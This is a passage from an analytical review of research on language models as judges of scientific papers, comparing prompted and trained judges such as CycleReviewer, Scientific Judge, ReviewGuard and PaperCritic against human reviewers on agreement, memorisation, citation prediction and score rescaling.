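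*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* repeats the comparison with newer models. GPT-5.5 split every review into separate concerns, and the researchers measured what share of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers also appeared in each model's review. For comparison, they left one human reviewer out of the reference group and measured how many of the weaknesses raised by the remaining reviewers that person had also found.

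GPT-5 raised 52% of the reviewers' concerns at ICLR and 33% at the journal Nature Communications, while a single human reviewer raised 27% and 14%. Most of this advantage comes from length. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews, and its reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11. When the researchers limited each review to the number of weaknesses one human reviewer typically raises, GPT-5 did about as well as a human. These results are less certain because a model from the same family as GPT-5 decided which concerns matched.

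GPT-5 raised 46% of the reviewers' concerns that the analysis classed as essential, but only 12% of the minor ones. This is encouraging for authors who want to find a paper's main weaknesses before submitting it. However, agreement doesn't establish that the concerns are correct, since a model and a reviewer can make the same mistake.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted all the weaknesses mentioned in model and human reviews into 14 themes by similarity of wording. A lack of comparisons with existing methods came up more often in the models' reviews, and too little attention to computing costs came up more often in the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that requests in model reviews were more often for additional experiments or analyses, while those in human reviews were more often for a clarification or a change to the text.

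### Other fields

Outside machine learning, much of the evidence comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade the research of British universities. Researchers usually lack grades for individual articles, so they use the submitting department's average grade instead. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports average rank correlations of 0.285 for GPT-4o, 0.252 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.239 for Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google. The true correlations must be higher, because departmental averages hide differences in quality between articles from the same department. GPT-4o-mini's correlations were positive in every field, and this range of subjects partly makes up for the lack of individual grades.

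*Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) sums up this line of work as showing that the rankings are informative but the predicted scores are too inaccurate to use. GPT-5's results at ICLR could be summarized in much the same way. Researchers also found they had to submit the same prompt several times and average the scores.

Models rank articles about equally well whether they read the full text or only the title and abstract. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* concludes that the scores are guesses based on patterns rather than genuine evaluations. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) found the same with 58 information science articles that a department had graded internally. The full text tended to raise ChatGPT's scores without bringing them closer to the human ones. Akella and colleagues found similar results when five of their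 models rated papers both from the abstract alone and from the full text. The full text reduced the average error by between 0.1 and 0.4 points for four of the models and increased it by 0.5 points for the fifth.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that models merely guess. Expert grades may depend heavily on the topic and ambition of the work, which the abstract shows. If so, even a careful reader of the full text would agree with the experts only slightly more than a reader of the abstract. But a judge that checks proofs or experiments should find problems in the full text that the abstract doesn't mention, and lower its scores. ChatGPT's scores went up with the full text, which suggests that the additional pages mostly gave it more of the authors' arguments for the work.

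Agreement also depends on what the judge rates. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* compared ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with human experts on 160 research abstracts. The models agreed moderately with the experts on overall quality and specific content, but much less on subjective criteria. They agreed more with one another than with the experts, as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on ICLR papers. All three models gave average scores fairly close to the experts', unlike GPT-5 at ICLR.

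### Papers that the model already knows

A model may also reproduce a conference's decisions because they were in its training data. ICLR's reviews and decisions are public and can end up there, as can reference lists, talks and blog posts that mention accepted papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* tested for this by giving recent Claude models only the titles of papers that already had a decision. The models could recall such papers and name their first authors. One version accepted every one of these papers that it reported recognising.

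A model that relies on recognising papers would appear to be a good judge in a test on well-known accepted papers, even though its judgments would not depend on their content. It could perform much worse on new submissions. It would also overrate a rejected paper if it recognised the paper as one that had since become popular.

Researchers mostly guard against memorisation by choosing models that finished training before the conference. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used models whose training data ended before ICLR 2026's submission period, and Vasu and colleagues used models with a knowledge cutoff before 2026. The second rule excludes the final decisions but is weaker, because a model could still have seen a preprint or, since ICLR reviews papers publicly, an early review. Removing the authors' names, as Vasu and colleagues did, helps only if the model doesn't recognise the text.

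Models may have memorised the decisions on older papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites a study by Georgantas (2026) that reports an AUROC of 0.82 on 300 ICLR submissions with known decisions. That is higher than any of the AUROCs for prompted models on ICLR 2026 papers, and close to the 0.83 that a judge with perfect knowledge would reach under the noise model. A result this high needs a check for memorisation before it counts as evidence of better judgement, and the test with titles is an easy way to do that.

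The same doubt applies to a finding by Akella and colleagues that seems to favour the models. Ratings from gpt-oss-120b correlated at 0.21 with the number of citations papers received in their first five years, compared with only 0.14 for human ratings. Akella and colleagues suggest that models pick up different signs of merit than reviewers do. But a paper with five years of citations had been public for at least that long, so the model may well have been trained on it and on later work that praised it, whereas the reviewers had to judge it before anyone had cited it.

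However, the nine models in that study agreed poorly with the reviewers even though many of the papers were probably in their training data.

### What holds across models and what doesn't

The leading closed models have fairly similar AUROCs on ICLR 2026 papers. The table's AUROCs for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are estimates calculated from the Mann-Whitney statistics, not figures reported in the studies. The AUROC for GPT-5 is also an estimate, which assumes that the model's scores for accepted and rejected papers are normally distributed.

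| Prompted judge | Source of the data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | 0.79 (calculated) |
| GPT-5 | *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* | 0.76 (calculated) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | 0.75 (calculated) |
| GPT-6 Astra, using percentiles | *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vasu and colleagues | 0.71 |
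| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | 0.69 (calculated) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, using percentiles | *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* | 0.66 |

All seven figures are above the estimate of 0.64 for one outside reviewer and below the 0.83 for a judge with perfect knowledge. The samples and prompts differ too much to rank the models. But the newest models do not have the highest figures, so the table shows no sign of the rapid progress that reasoning models made on JudgeBench. Better problem-solving helps less here because nobody can deduce which papers a particular committee will like.

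Most of the models' scores also vary less than human ratings. The standard deviation was 1.0 for GPT-5, 0.8 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, compared with 1.9 for individual human ratings. Some reduction is sensible, because part of the spread in human ratings is noise that a judge shouldn't imitate. The reduction is harmful when it leaves papers tied on the same score, and these ties probably help explain why GPT-6 Astra's percentiles predicted decisions so much better than its ordinary ratings.

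How high a paper's rating is depends on both the model and the prompt. Vasu and colleagues gave all their models the same instructions, and the average rating still ranged from 3.6 for GPT-5.5 to 8.0 for the open model Qwen3 VL. Qin and colleagues cut one model's average error by more than a third by changing its instructions, but its ranking of the papers did not improve. Ratings also differed among one company's models: GPT-5 rated ICLR 2026 papers 2.5 points higher than the reviewers did, GPT-5.4 matched them on rejected papers, and GPT-5.5 rated papers almost a point below the estimated human average. An acceptance threshold chosen for one of these models would therefore be wrong for another.

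## Models trained to judge papers, compared with prompted models

The third premise of Weng and colleagues' argument is that a model trained on peer reviews judges papers better than a prompted model. When they tested this in 2024 by giving both kinds of model the same papers, the trained model did better by a wide margin. Most margins are smaller in comparisons from 2026, which include newer prompted models and models trained on other targets, such as citation counts or individual criticisms.

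### CycleReviewer

Weng and colleagues trained CycleReviewer on 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024 and kept another 782 for testing. They went through the training papers twelve times and adjusted only a small set of added weights, because adjusting all 123 billion parameters would have taken far more computing power. CycleReviewer's score for each test paper is the average rating from its simulated reviewers.

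The comparison covers six prompted models from 2024. Weng and colleagues included the review procedure of The AI Scientist, which shows the model an example review, has it reconsider its draft and combines several reviews. The errors in the table are proxy errors, measured against a paper's other reviewers.

| Judge | MAE | MSE | Decisions right | Macro F1 | Macro F1 if every verdict were the same |
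|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 0.92 | 1.43 | 74.2% | 74.0 | 42.6 |
| One human reviewer | 1.16 | 2.34 | 75.4% | 75.4 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.34 | 3.02 | 51.0% | 50.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.53 | 3.44 | 53.1% | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| GLM-4 | 1.81 | 4.45 | 49.5% | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 1.83 | 4.62 | 45.1% | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.23 | 6.40 | 48.1% | 32.4 | 32.5 |
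| GPT-4o | 2.24 | 6.61 | 52.6% | 34.5 | 34.5 |

CycleReviewer has the lowest error and makes the right decision almost as often as a human reviewer. The human figure is inflated because the reviewer's own rating influenced the actual decision. The abstract reports that CycleReviewer's MAE is 26.89% lower than a human reviewer's and its MSE 48.77% lower, but the reductions calculated from the table are 21% and 39%.

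#### Which reference score the errors use

The reference score is the maximum of the other reviewers' ratings in the paper's formula, but their average in its text. Using the maximum would favour generous judges.

Weng and colleagues probably used the average of the other reviewers' scores, since the reported human error of 1.16 points is close to what that would give. Qin and colleagues found that two reviewers differ by 1.4 points on average. If that disagreement is roughly normally distributed and each paper has three or four reviews, one reviewer should differ from the average of the others by about 1.2 points and from the highest of the others by 1.4 to 1.5.

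#### What the errors say about insight

We estimated earlier that a judge that gives every ICLR 2024 paper the average rating would have an MAE of about 1.0 against the mean of all the reviewers, which corresponds to an MSE of about 1.55. CycleReviewer did better against the same mean, with an MAE of 0.87 and an MSE of 1.25. All six prompted models did worse than the constant score, with MAEs between 1.23 and 2.30.

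CycleReviewer's MSE is 20% below that of the constant score, which means its scores must have a correlation of at least 0.44 with the reviewers' mean rating if both teams' papers had a similar spread of ratings. CycleReviewer therefore seems to have learned something about which papers reviewers prefer.

The prompted models' large errors may come mostly from scoring all papers too high or too low, so they don't show that these models learned less. A rank correlation could help test this, but Weng and colleagues don't report one. Better instructions might also have greatly reduced the errors, since they brought DeepSeek-V3.2's error down to 0.94 in Qin and colleagues' test, close to CycleReviewer's 0.87.

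#### Judges that gave every paper the same verdict

The decisions have a similar problem. Suppose that a judge accepts every paper and that the conference accepted a share *p* of them. When the judge accepts, it is right with probability *p*, and it finds all the accepted papers, so its F1 score for accepting combines a precision of *p* with a recall of 1. It never rejects anything, so its F1 score for rejecting is 0. Macro F1 is the average of the two:

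$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

The same formula holds for a judge that rejects every paper, with *p* as the share that the conference rejected. GPT-4o was right on 52.6% of papers. If it had given every paper the same verdict, its macro F1 would be 0.526/1.526, or 34.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, which is the figure in the table. The scores of GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also match the formula to within a tenth of a point.

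Each of these four models must have given nearly all the papers the same verdict, so an accuracy near 50% means only that about half the test papers were accepted. A model that ranked the papers perfectly but rated all of them above its own threshold would have got the same result. The four models can't all have given constant verdicts on a single set of papers, because their four accuracies differ and constant verdicts could produce only two, the share of papers accepted (*p*) and the share rejected (1 − *p*). The models may also have judged slightly different subsets, since several of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of papers out of 782.

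Gemini 1.5 Pro varied its verdicts but was right only 51% of the time. This is evidence of poor judgement, although Gemini had the lowest error of the prompted models. DeepSeek-V2.5 also varied its verdicts and was right less than half the time.

CycleReviewer's macro F1 of 74.0 means that it doesn't give every paper the same verdict. If its scores for accepted and rejected papers are normally distributed, 74% accuracy on a balanced set corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82. The best prompted model in the previous section had a lower AUROC, 0.79, on ICLR 2026 papers.

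#### Possible leaks and a missing comparison

An AUROC this high is reason to check whether the decisions leaked into the test. Weng and colleagues took the papers' LaTeX source from arXiv, a preprint server, whenever they could. Authors often upload the final version there, and ICLR's template has a setting that labels accepted papers as published at the conference. The dataset section doesn't mention removing such signs of acceptance, and a judge could have learned what they mean from the 4,189 training papers. Mistral also released CycleReviewer's base model in July 2024, half a year after ICLR announced its decisions, so the model's training data may include them. None of this proves a leak, but a test on a later conference would be more convincing.

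The table also has no results for Mistral-Large-2 prompted to judge papers without training on reviews. Readers therefore can't tell how much of CycleReviewer's advantage comes from that training and how much comes from the base model, the averaging of several simulated reviews or the output format.

### Scientific Judge

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* provides the missing comparison by testing every model before and after training. It introduces Scientific Judge, a family of open models that predict which of two papers has more citations. The researchers use citations as a sign of how much a field values a paper, but acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

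The latest version of the paper uses 720,341 training pairs drawn from arXiv papers published through 2024. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and a similar period, and their citation counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Physics papers make up 83% of the pairs and computer science papers about 10%. The test pairs are easier because their citation counts differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count.

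Scientific Judge receives only the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers and has to pick the one with the higher citation count. It therefore can't check a proof or an experiment, and it learns something closer to predicting how much attention a paper will get than to reviewing it.

#### Learning from right and wrong choices

Training uses reinforcement learning, with no written assessments to imitate. For each pair of papers, the model produces eight answers, each consisting of some reasoning and a choice. A right choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each answer's reward *r_i* with the others in its group:

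$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of the eight choices are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right choice gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training makes the reasoning behind the right choices a little more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones much less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair. A further term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

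#### Results in two versions of the paper

The first and latest versions of *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* both trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The first tested models on 728 pairs of papers, and the latest on 1,000. To get a pair right, a model must pick the right paper in both orders.

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, prompted | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained as Scientific Judge | 80.6% | 82.7% |
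| GPT-5.2 Thinking, prompted | 72.7% | not listed here |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 75.7% | not listed here |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, prompted | not tested | 81.6% |

Training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 13 to 14 points. In the first version, this put it 4.9 points ahead of the best prompted model, Gemini 3 Pro. In the latest version, it is 1.1 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was not trained for this task.

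A lead of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs, each model's score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both models judged the same pairs, but the lead is only 11 pairs. It would be statistically significant only if exactly one model was right on about 31 pairs or fewer, which is unlikely because each model got more than 170 wrong.

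The test sets differ, so the scores in the two columns aren't strictly comparable. The new set seems slightly easier, because the prompted Qwen3-30B scored 3.4 points higher on it. But GPT-5.4 scored 8.9 points higher than GPT-5.2 had, and most of that 8.9-point increase is probably due to a better model.

It may also reflect better recall of training data, because the main test uses papers from before 2025, and a model's training data may already show how successful they became. The latest version checks for this by testing Qwen3-30B on papers that appeared after Alibaba released the model in July 2025. On 194 pairs from September to December 2025, training raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. Scientific Judge can therefore predict which new papers will attract more citations, at least in their first months. GPT-5.4's 81.6% on older papers doesn't show that it can do the same.

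Qwen2.5-32B performed best in the first version, reaching 83.7% after training. Its 8-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be due to chance.

#### How much of the gain is position bias

The first version also reports results for smaller models, which show that training corrects more than one kind of error.

| Model | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 7.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 23.5% | 73.2% |
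| Qwen2.5, 7B | 45.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 62.2% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 36.8% | 57.3% |

The smallest model gained 65 points, starting from 7%. Guessing would score 25% under the two-order rule, as on JudgeBench, so the model must have chosen mostly by position before training. Much of its gain must therefore come from learning to give the same answer in both orders. For the larger models, the accuracies alone don't show how much of the gain comes from consistency and how much from better predictions.

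The rule also makes another result hard to compare. To judge a separate experiment on research ideas, the researchers used a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the open model GLM-5. On their citation benchmark, the vote was right 84.4% of the time, more often than either version of the trained Qwen3-30B. But they describe showing each judge a pair only once, in random order, so guessing would score 50%. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to the vote and to Scientific Judge.

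#### Other fields and reviewers' ratings

Training helps less when the test differs from the training data. In the first version, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B only on computer science papers. Its accuracy in physics rose from 59.4% to 65.8%, compared with 78.7% after training on all fields. Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.5% to 63.9%.

In the first version, training raised Qwen3-30B's score from 45.0% to 71.2% on 160 pairs of biology preprints, a field absent from the training data. In the latest version, the score rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of only nine pairs. The apparent benefit of training shrank from 26 points to 6 almost entirely because the prompted model did better, while the trained model's score hardly changed. A weak result for a prompted model can make training look far more useful than it is.

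The test most relevant to Weng and colleagues' premise uses reviewers' ratings. The researchers took ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2026 and, within each year, removed the half whose reviewers were least confident and the half whose reviewers disagreed most. They then paired papers from the highest-rated tenth of what remained with papers from the lowest-rated tenth. In the first version, training on citations raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on these 611 pairs from 76.8% to 87.7%.

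This shows that citations and reviewers' ratings share something a model can learn from abstracts. But the median rating gap between the two papers in a pair is 6.1 points, enough to separate a clear accept from a clear reject. A human reviewer should rarely get such a pair wrong. The difficult decisions at ICLR are between papers rated about one point apart. The published results on these pairs include no GPT or Gemini model, so they can't show whether Scientific Judge agrees with reviewers more closely than a leading prompted model does.

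### ReviewGuard

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, also train a judge on citations, but theirs gives each paper a rating from 1 to 10. They want to find good papers that conferences rejected. They first trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on conference reviews and called the result the Expert model. They then continued with GRPO, using a reward that depends on the rating *r* and the paper's citation count *c*:

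$$R = 10 - 1.8\,\left|r - \min\left(10, \tfrac{c}{5}\right)\right| + 4 \ \text{ if } c > 150 \text{ and } r \ge 7$$

The last term applies only when both conditions hold. A paper with 25 citations has a target rating of 5, so a rating of 5 earns 10 points and a rating of 7 earns 6.4. A paper with 200 citations has a target of 10, and a rating of 8 earns 10.4 points because of the bonus. Every paper with 50 or more citations has the same target, whatever its field.

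The main test uses the 1,000 most-cited papers among 2,365 that conferences rejected and other venues later published. ReviewGuard's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers. Among the prompted models, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 0.748 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 0.156. DeepSeek-R1 had a slightly lower squared error and slightly higher accuracy than ReviewGuard. Even if these results are accepted as reported, the best prompted model is about as good as the trained one.

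There are several reasons to doubt these figures:

- The Expert model's correlation is 0.681 in one place and 0.712 in another, and a caption gives ReviewGuard 0.762 instead of 0.776.
- Rasool and colleagues write that no test paper was in the Expert model's training data, but they also describe training it on 20,861 papers, which is the size of the whole dataset.
- Reviewers gave the most-cited tenth of the papers an average of 5.32 and the least-cited tenth 5.06, with little pattern in between. It is hard to see how such ratings could correlate at 0.492 with citations.
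- On the validation set, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.461, far below its result on the test set.

Memorized information may also have helped ReviewGuard. One paper it supposedly rescued is MMBench, a well-known test for models that handle images and text. Reviewers gave it 5.25 on average, ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it now has 1,618 citations. The base model's training data may have included later papers that used MMBench.

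ReviewGuard therefore adds little to the case for trained judges.

### Imitating reviews and finding sound criticisms

OpenReviewer, DeepReview and ReviewRL, three systems from 2025, stay closer to CycleReviewer's method. According to *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), OpenReviewer and DeepReview learned to reproduce reviews written by people or by language models. ReviewRL instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how its review compared with a human one and how close its score was to the human score.

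Rasool and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepReview and a 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer, neither of which was trained to predict citations. Both had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with citations, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's but less than half of DeepSeek-R1's 0.748. Their accuracy was about 63 to 64%, while DeepSeek-R1 and ReviewGuard scored above 92%. Rasool and colleagues state that all the models followed the same protocol, but such a wide gap between the two groups raises some doubt about whether the test conditions were the same.

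#### A different training target

Ryu and colleagues object to imitating human reviews, because these mix serious criticisms with mistakes and matters of taste. They want a judge that finds reasons to doubt a paper's claims. They call a criticism sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold.

The dataset contains 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62% of them and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 labelled 27% of the criticisms as both sound and substantive, 28% as sound but not substantive, and 45% as not sound. Three experts also labelled 226 criticisms. The correlation between GPT-5.4's labels and the experts' was 0.62, about the same as the correlation among the experts (0.60).

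Ryu and colleagues made PaperCritic by first training Qwen3-4B to write sound and substantive criticisms. In the second stage, the model writes a list of criticisms for a paper and receives the list's F1 score as its reward. Precision is the share of the listed criticisms that are sound and substantive. Recall is the share of the good criticisms already in the dataset that the list includes. Smaller models make these judgments during training, and the one that checks soundness was trained using GPT-5.4.

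The test covers 100 papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The F1 scores in the table are averages over papers, so they don't follow directly from the average precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic (4B) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (prompted) | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (prompted) | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 | 33.1 |
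| Best 4B model with an older training method | 25 | 34–35 | 23.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B (prompted) | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 | not tested |

PaperCritic has the highest F1 because a larger share of its criticisms are good, but Claude Opus 5 finds more of the known problems (74% compared with 51%). F1 doesn't account for what a particular reader needs, so an author who wants to hear of every serious weakness before submitting might still prefer Claude's list, although about 70% of it consists of unsound or minor points.

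GPT-5.4 labelled the data, was the teacher for the soundness model and graded the test, so PaperCritic, unlike the prompted models, was trained on its grader's standards. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini 3.8 Flash, PaperCritic's lead grew from about 6 points to 11, so the way GPT-5.4 grades doesn't explain the lead. But the labels behind the reference list still come from GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2 wrote many of the criticisms.

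The human evaluation is too small to establish whether experts prefer PaperCritic's reviews to DeepSeek's. Seven experts each compared two reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If all seven had chosen at random, five or more would have picked PaperCritic's 23% of the time.

The training recipe also does not always beat prompting. Ryu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, a larger model, which then reached an F1 of 34.9, below both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5. They suggest that the base model was worse or that they had not tuned the training enough.

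#### How the older methods did

Ryu and colleagues' comparison with older training methods is the most relevant to Weng and colleagues' premise. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in several ways, including imitation of reviews, as in CycleReviewer and DeepReview, and a reward for reviews that compare well with human ones, as in ReviewRL. These methods raised the model's F1 from 11.2 to at most 23.7. The five prompted frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) scored between 25.0 and 39.3.

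On this measure, learning to imitate reviews helped a small model but did not bring it level with the best prompted models. CycleReviewer, which is about thirty times larger, could still do better. The test also measures how sound a model's criticisms are, whereas most of these methods train models to resemble human reviews and match their scores, so a model could predict ratings well and still write poor criticisms.

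### Trained and prompted scores side by side

| Trained judge | Date | Target | Measure | Trained score | Best prompted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 2024 | Reviewers' ratings | MAE (lower is better) | 0.92 | 1.34 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| CycleReviewer | 2024 | Accept or reject | Accuracy | 74.2% | 53.1% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Scientific Judge 30B, first version | 2026 | Which paper has more citations | Accuracy in both orders | 80.6% | 75.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
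| Scientific Judge 30B, latest version | 2026 | Which paper has more citations | Accuracy in both orders | 82.7% | 81.6% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| ReviewGuard | 2026 | Citations of rejected papers | Rank correlation | 0.776 | 0.748 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| PaperCritic | 2026 | Sound and substantive criticisms | F1 | 45.1 | 39.3 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Older methods, retrained by Ryu and colleagues | 2026 | Mostly human reviews and scores | F1 for sound and substantive criticisms | 23.7 | 39.3 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |

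CycleReviewer has the widest leads over prompted models, but its comparisons are also the oldest. On decisions, the best prompted model scored 53.1% and gave nearly every paper the same verdict. Scientific Judge is the only entry compared with two generations of prompted models, and its lead fell from about 5 points over the older generation to 1 over the newer. That comparison used citations, so the gap on reviewers' ratings may not have shrunk in the same way. Weng and colleagues' claim is about ratings, and the comparison on ratings includes no prompted model released after 2024.

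## Why trained judges score higher, where they do

A trained judge may agree more closely with human reviewers because it ranks papers better, or only because it has learned how harshly the conference marks. Without training, it is easy to correct how harshly a prompted model marks, but much harder to improve its ranking. The table lists six possible explanations and, for each, an observation that would help distinguish it from the others.

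| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judges know the conference's average rating and spread | Rescaling the prompted scores closes the gap | Tested: explains most of the error gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Training as an assistant makes prompted models lenient | The same model marks more harshly before that training | Conjecture |
| Trained judges rank papers better | The gap remains in rank correlation or pairwise accuracy | Tested: a real gain, of uncertain size |
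| Prompted models are bad at giving scores | The same model does better when it compares papers | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Trained judges learn reviewers' habits or surface cues | Simple features of the papers account for the gain | Indirect evidence |
| The prompted models were weak or old | The gap shrinks with a newer model | Tested for citations, not for reviewers' ratings |

### Level and spread

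A model trained on thousands of ICLR reviews has learned roughly where the average rating lies and how rarely reviewers give an 8. A prompted model has to guess. If this were the whole difference, shifting and stretching the prompted scores would remove it. Qin and colleagues rescale a model's scores *A* to match the human ratings *H* with the formula

$$A' = aA + b, \qquad a = \frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_A}, \qquad b = \mu_H - a\,\mu_A$$

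Here μ is an average and σ a standard deviation. The factor *a* makes the two standard deviations equal and *b* makes the averages equal. Because *a* is positive, the papers stay in the same order.

Suppose reviewers give five papers mean ratings of 3 to 7 and a model gives them scores of 6 to 8. The human ratings average 5, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the model's scores average 7, with a standard deviation of 0.71. So *a* is 2 and *b* is 5 − 2 × 7, or −9.

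| Paper | Human rating | Model's score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| E | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mean absolute error | | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The remaining error comes from papers B and C, which the model put in the wrong order. The rank correlation is 0.9 before and after.

The model in this example ranks papers unusually well. For a weaker one, matching the human spread can do harm, because it also magnifies the model's mistakes. If the scores have a Pearson correlation of *r* with the human ratings, the mean squared error after rescaling is

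$$2(1-r)\,\sigma_H^2$$

Predicting the average rating for every paper gives an error of σ_H², so the rescaled scores have a larger error than this whenever *r* is below 0.5. Multiplying *a* by *r* pulls the scores towards the average and reduces the error to (1 − r²)σ_H², the lowest possible with any shift and stretch.

#### Ten prompts for the same model

Qin and colleagues tested putting the correction in the instructions instead, using ten prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2. The model rated 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers in whole numbers from 1 to 10. Five of the prompts built on one another. The first contained the paper and the review form, and the next two added reviewer guidelines and rules of conduct. The fourth told the model to act as a selective area chair who chooses the lower rating when undecided.

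The fifth prompt gave the typical mean rating at large conferences as around 5.0 to 5.5. It instructed the model to form a preliminary rating privately, then usually lower that rating by about one point, or by up to two if the paper had noticeable weaknesses. The other five prompts varied the tone or depth of the review.

| Prompt | Average excess over human rating | MAE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
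| Paper and review form | 1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Adding reviewer guidelines | 1.40 | 1.53 | 0.392 |
| Adding rules of conduct | 1.40 | 1.53 | 0.399 |
| Selective area chair | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Past averages, with orders to mark down | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |
| Neutral tone | 1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Sceptical tone | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |

The prompt with past averages brought the model's mean almost exactly to the human level but produced the worst ranking of all ten. Qin and colleagues changed several instructions at once, so they can't tell which change made the ranking worse. One possible reason is that the model decided how much to take off each paper's score, and this extra judgment added error. Subtracting the same amount from every score after the review would have fixed the average without changing the order.

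#### How much of the gap rescaling removes

Qin and colleagues trained SciBERT, a small text model, to predict human ratings and tested it only on papers left out of its training. Its results make it possible to calculate how much of the gap comes from a language model scoring papers too high or too low overall. With the neutral prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored papers 1.33 points too high on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 1.127. Its mean squared error was therefore 1.33² + 1.127², or 3.04, and subtracting 1.33 from every score would reduce it to 1.27.

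| Judge | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, neutral prompt | 3.04 |
| The average rating for every paper | 1.55 (estimate) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with 1.33 subtracted from every score | 1.27 |
| SciBERT, trained on human ratings | 0.98 (estimate) |

The two estimates assume that errors are roughly normally distributed. By these estimates, subtracting a constant from the prompted model's scores removes about 86% of the gap between it and the trained model, and changing the spread of the scores as well would gain almost nothing.

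The subtraction also brings DeepSeek-V3.2's mean squared error against the reviewers' average level with CycleReviewer's, which was 1.25. The samples differ, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is a later model that may have seen ICLR 2024's public reviews during training. But the correction needs very little data, since 50 rated papers would be enough to estimate the shift with a standard error of about 0.16 points.

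The Brier scores that Vasu and colleagues report for ICLR 2026 papers also separate how harshly a model rates papers from how well it ranks them. The researchers first used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, to turn each model's ratings into probabilities of acceptance. The harsh GPT-5.5 and the more generous Gemini 3.5 Flash then scored nearly the same, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a clear lead, so its advantage was in distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones.

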